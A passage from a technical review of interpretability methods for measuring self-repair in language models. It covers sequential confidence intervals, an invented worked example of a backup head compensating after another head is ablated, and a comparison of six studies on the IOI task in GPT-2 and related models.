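√[ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)], where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here δ is the total error allowed, such as 0.05, and δₙ is the share of it allotted to the nth check. The shares add up to δ however long the experiment runs. Unlimited checking widens the interval. After 2,000 prompts, it extends 0.070 either way, compared with 0.030 for a single planned check.

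A method based on betting gives narrower intervals when scores vary little. For each possible average m, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that m is wrong. Each score multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(score − m), where λ is a stake chosen beforehand. If m is the true average, the chance of the total ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, so the interval excludes every m for which the total reaches 20.

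Asiaee applied both methods to circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97% of the normal behavior on average. The betting method established a recovery of at least 95% after 357 prompts, while the simple method had not done so after 2,000. In simulations, the betting intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of runs. Asiaee states that the intervals always met their target, but 93% would fall short of the 95% target used in the main examples, so this can only be true if the target for that simulation was lower.

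Confidence sequences also let researchers look for unusual prompts. They can draw some prompts from the ordinary distribution and others from a group where they expect strong repair, then weight the results to recover the average for the ordinary distribution. This works only if every ordinary prompt has some chance of selection, so they can't reweight an analysis limited to the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects.

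Logit margins have no fixed limits, so these two methods don't apply to them directly. Researchers would have to limit the scores to a wide range chosen in advance or use versions of the methods that make further assumptions. They would still need to correct for testing many heads. As Asiaee notes, a precise estimate doesn't show that the measure captures the right mechanism. A narrow interval around an estimated repair of one logit fits release and backup equally well.

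### An invented example

Suppose a team studies head A in two models. In both, A directly contributes 1.60 logits to the margin. The team uses one set of prompts to pick a later head, B, as a possible backup, then takes its measurements on 400 new prompts with normalisation fixed. It decides beforehand to treat any effect below 0.16 logits, 10% of A's direct contribution, as negligible.

| Margin, logits | Model 1, prompt 1 | Model 1, prompt 2 | Model 1, average | Model 2, average |
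|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.1 | 1.2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Remove A | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| Remove B | 3.6 | 0.9 | 2.60 | 2.92 |
| Remove A and B | 2.2 | −0.1 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| Remove A, freeze B | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.80 | 2.68 |

In both models, B's direct contribution rises from 0.40 to 1.00 when the team removes A. None of 19 matched removals raises it by more than 0.12, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. When A is at half strength, B contributes 0.70, and the rise is gradual on individual prompts.

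**In model 1, the tests agree.** The damage from removing A is 0.60, so the model has repaired 1.00 of the lost 1.60. The interaction on prompt 1 is

3.4 + 3.6 − 4.1 − 2.2 = 0.7

and on prompt 2 it is 0.5. The two intact margins differ by 2.9, but the interactions differ by only 0.2, which is why pairing helps. Across all prompts the interaction averages 0.60. With a standard deviation of 0.8, its standard error is 0.8/√400 = 0.04, and the 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.68.

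B's support for the answer is 3.00 − 2.60 = 0.40 in the intact model and 2.40 − 1.40 = 1.00 without A. Freezing B causes a drop of 2.40 − 1.80 = 0.60. The team can conclude that a Hydra effect accounts for 0.60 of the 1.00 logits of repair. The other 0.40 comes from elsewhere and would need separate tests.

In model 2, the tests disagree. B's direct contribution rises just as much, but the interaction and the loss from freezing B are both only 0.12, each with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.20. The effect is above zero, but the team can't call it negligible because its 90% interval, 0.05 to 0.19, extends past the 0.16 limit for a negligible effect.

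With further measurements, the team finds a suppressing head that cancels 80% of whatever A and B write. It contributes −1.60 in the intact model and −0.80 without A. Freezing B leaves this head less to suppress, so its contribution shrinks to −0.32, which offsets most of the loss from freezing B. If the team holds the suppressing head at −0.80 before freezing B, the margin falls by 0.60, from 2.80 to 2.20.

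B's new support is therefore real, but the answer barely depends on it. Without B's response, release would still have repaired 1.28 of the 1.60 logits. The team should report release as the main explanation and B as a smaller contributor. It should also test more prompts before deciding whether B's net effect is negligible. If the team had measured only B's direct contribution, it would have reached the same conclusion for both models.

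### Which steps the main studies took

The table compares six studies with the sequence. The right-hand column lists the most important gaps.

| Study | Steps taken | Steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (IOI backups) | Logit margin; joint removal of the name movers; contributions before and after | Matched controls, dose and freezing, which later studies added; separately trained copies of the model |
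| McGrath and colleagues (Chinchilla) | One logit measure throughout; contributions of all later layers, with their signs | Joint ablation; matched controls; dose; freezing; single heads |
| Rushing and Nanda (single heads across models) | Ordinary text; several model families; separate estimate for normalisation; signs of individual neurons | New tokens for the neurons chosen; joint ablation; matched controls; freezing of chosen responders |
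| Gong and colleagues (conditional co-ablation) | Separate prompts; fixed normalisation; matched controls; partial removal; freezing | Interval for the interaction; controls matched on lost direct contribution; support for the answer from each backup |
| Ahmad and colleagues (dose law) | Units fixed in advance; new doses; correction for many tests; sign at each dose; four models | Tasks with longer answers; components that respond only when a whole signal disappears |
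| Kousar and Zia (MambaVision) | Equivalence margin; matched controls; paired intervals; joint ablation | Contributions of surviving blocks; dose; freezing of responders; repeated training |

McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that they had not performed joint ablation. They could not tell whether a later layer replaced only the lost contribution to the answer or also the information that the ablated layer had passed to other layers.

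IOI is the only case where researchers have attempted nearly every step, but the results don't combine easily because Gong et al. and Ahmad et al. intervened on the name movers in different ways. The sign of a head's response in one study therefore can't be paired with its dose response in the other. Someone would need to run the whole sequence with the same intervention and prompts.

None of the six studies compared copies of the same model trained from different random seeds. Kousar and Zia could not, because MambaVision's developers released only one trained model of each size. So the IOI backups may be typical of models with GPT-2's architecture and training data, or they may be specific to the one trained model that everyone has studied.
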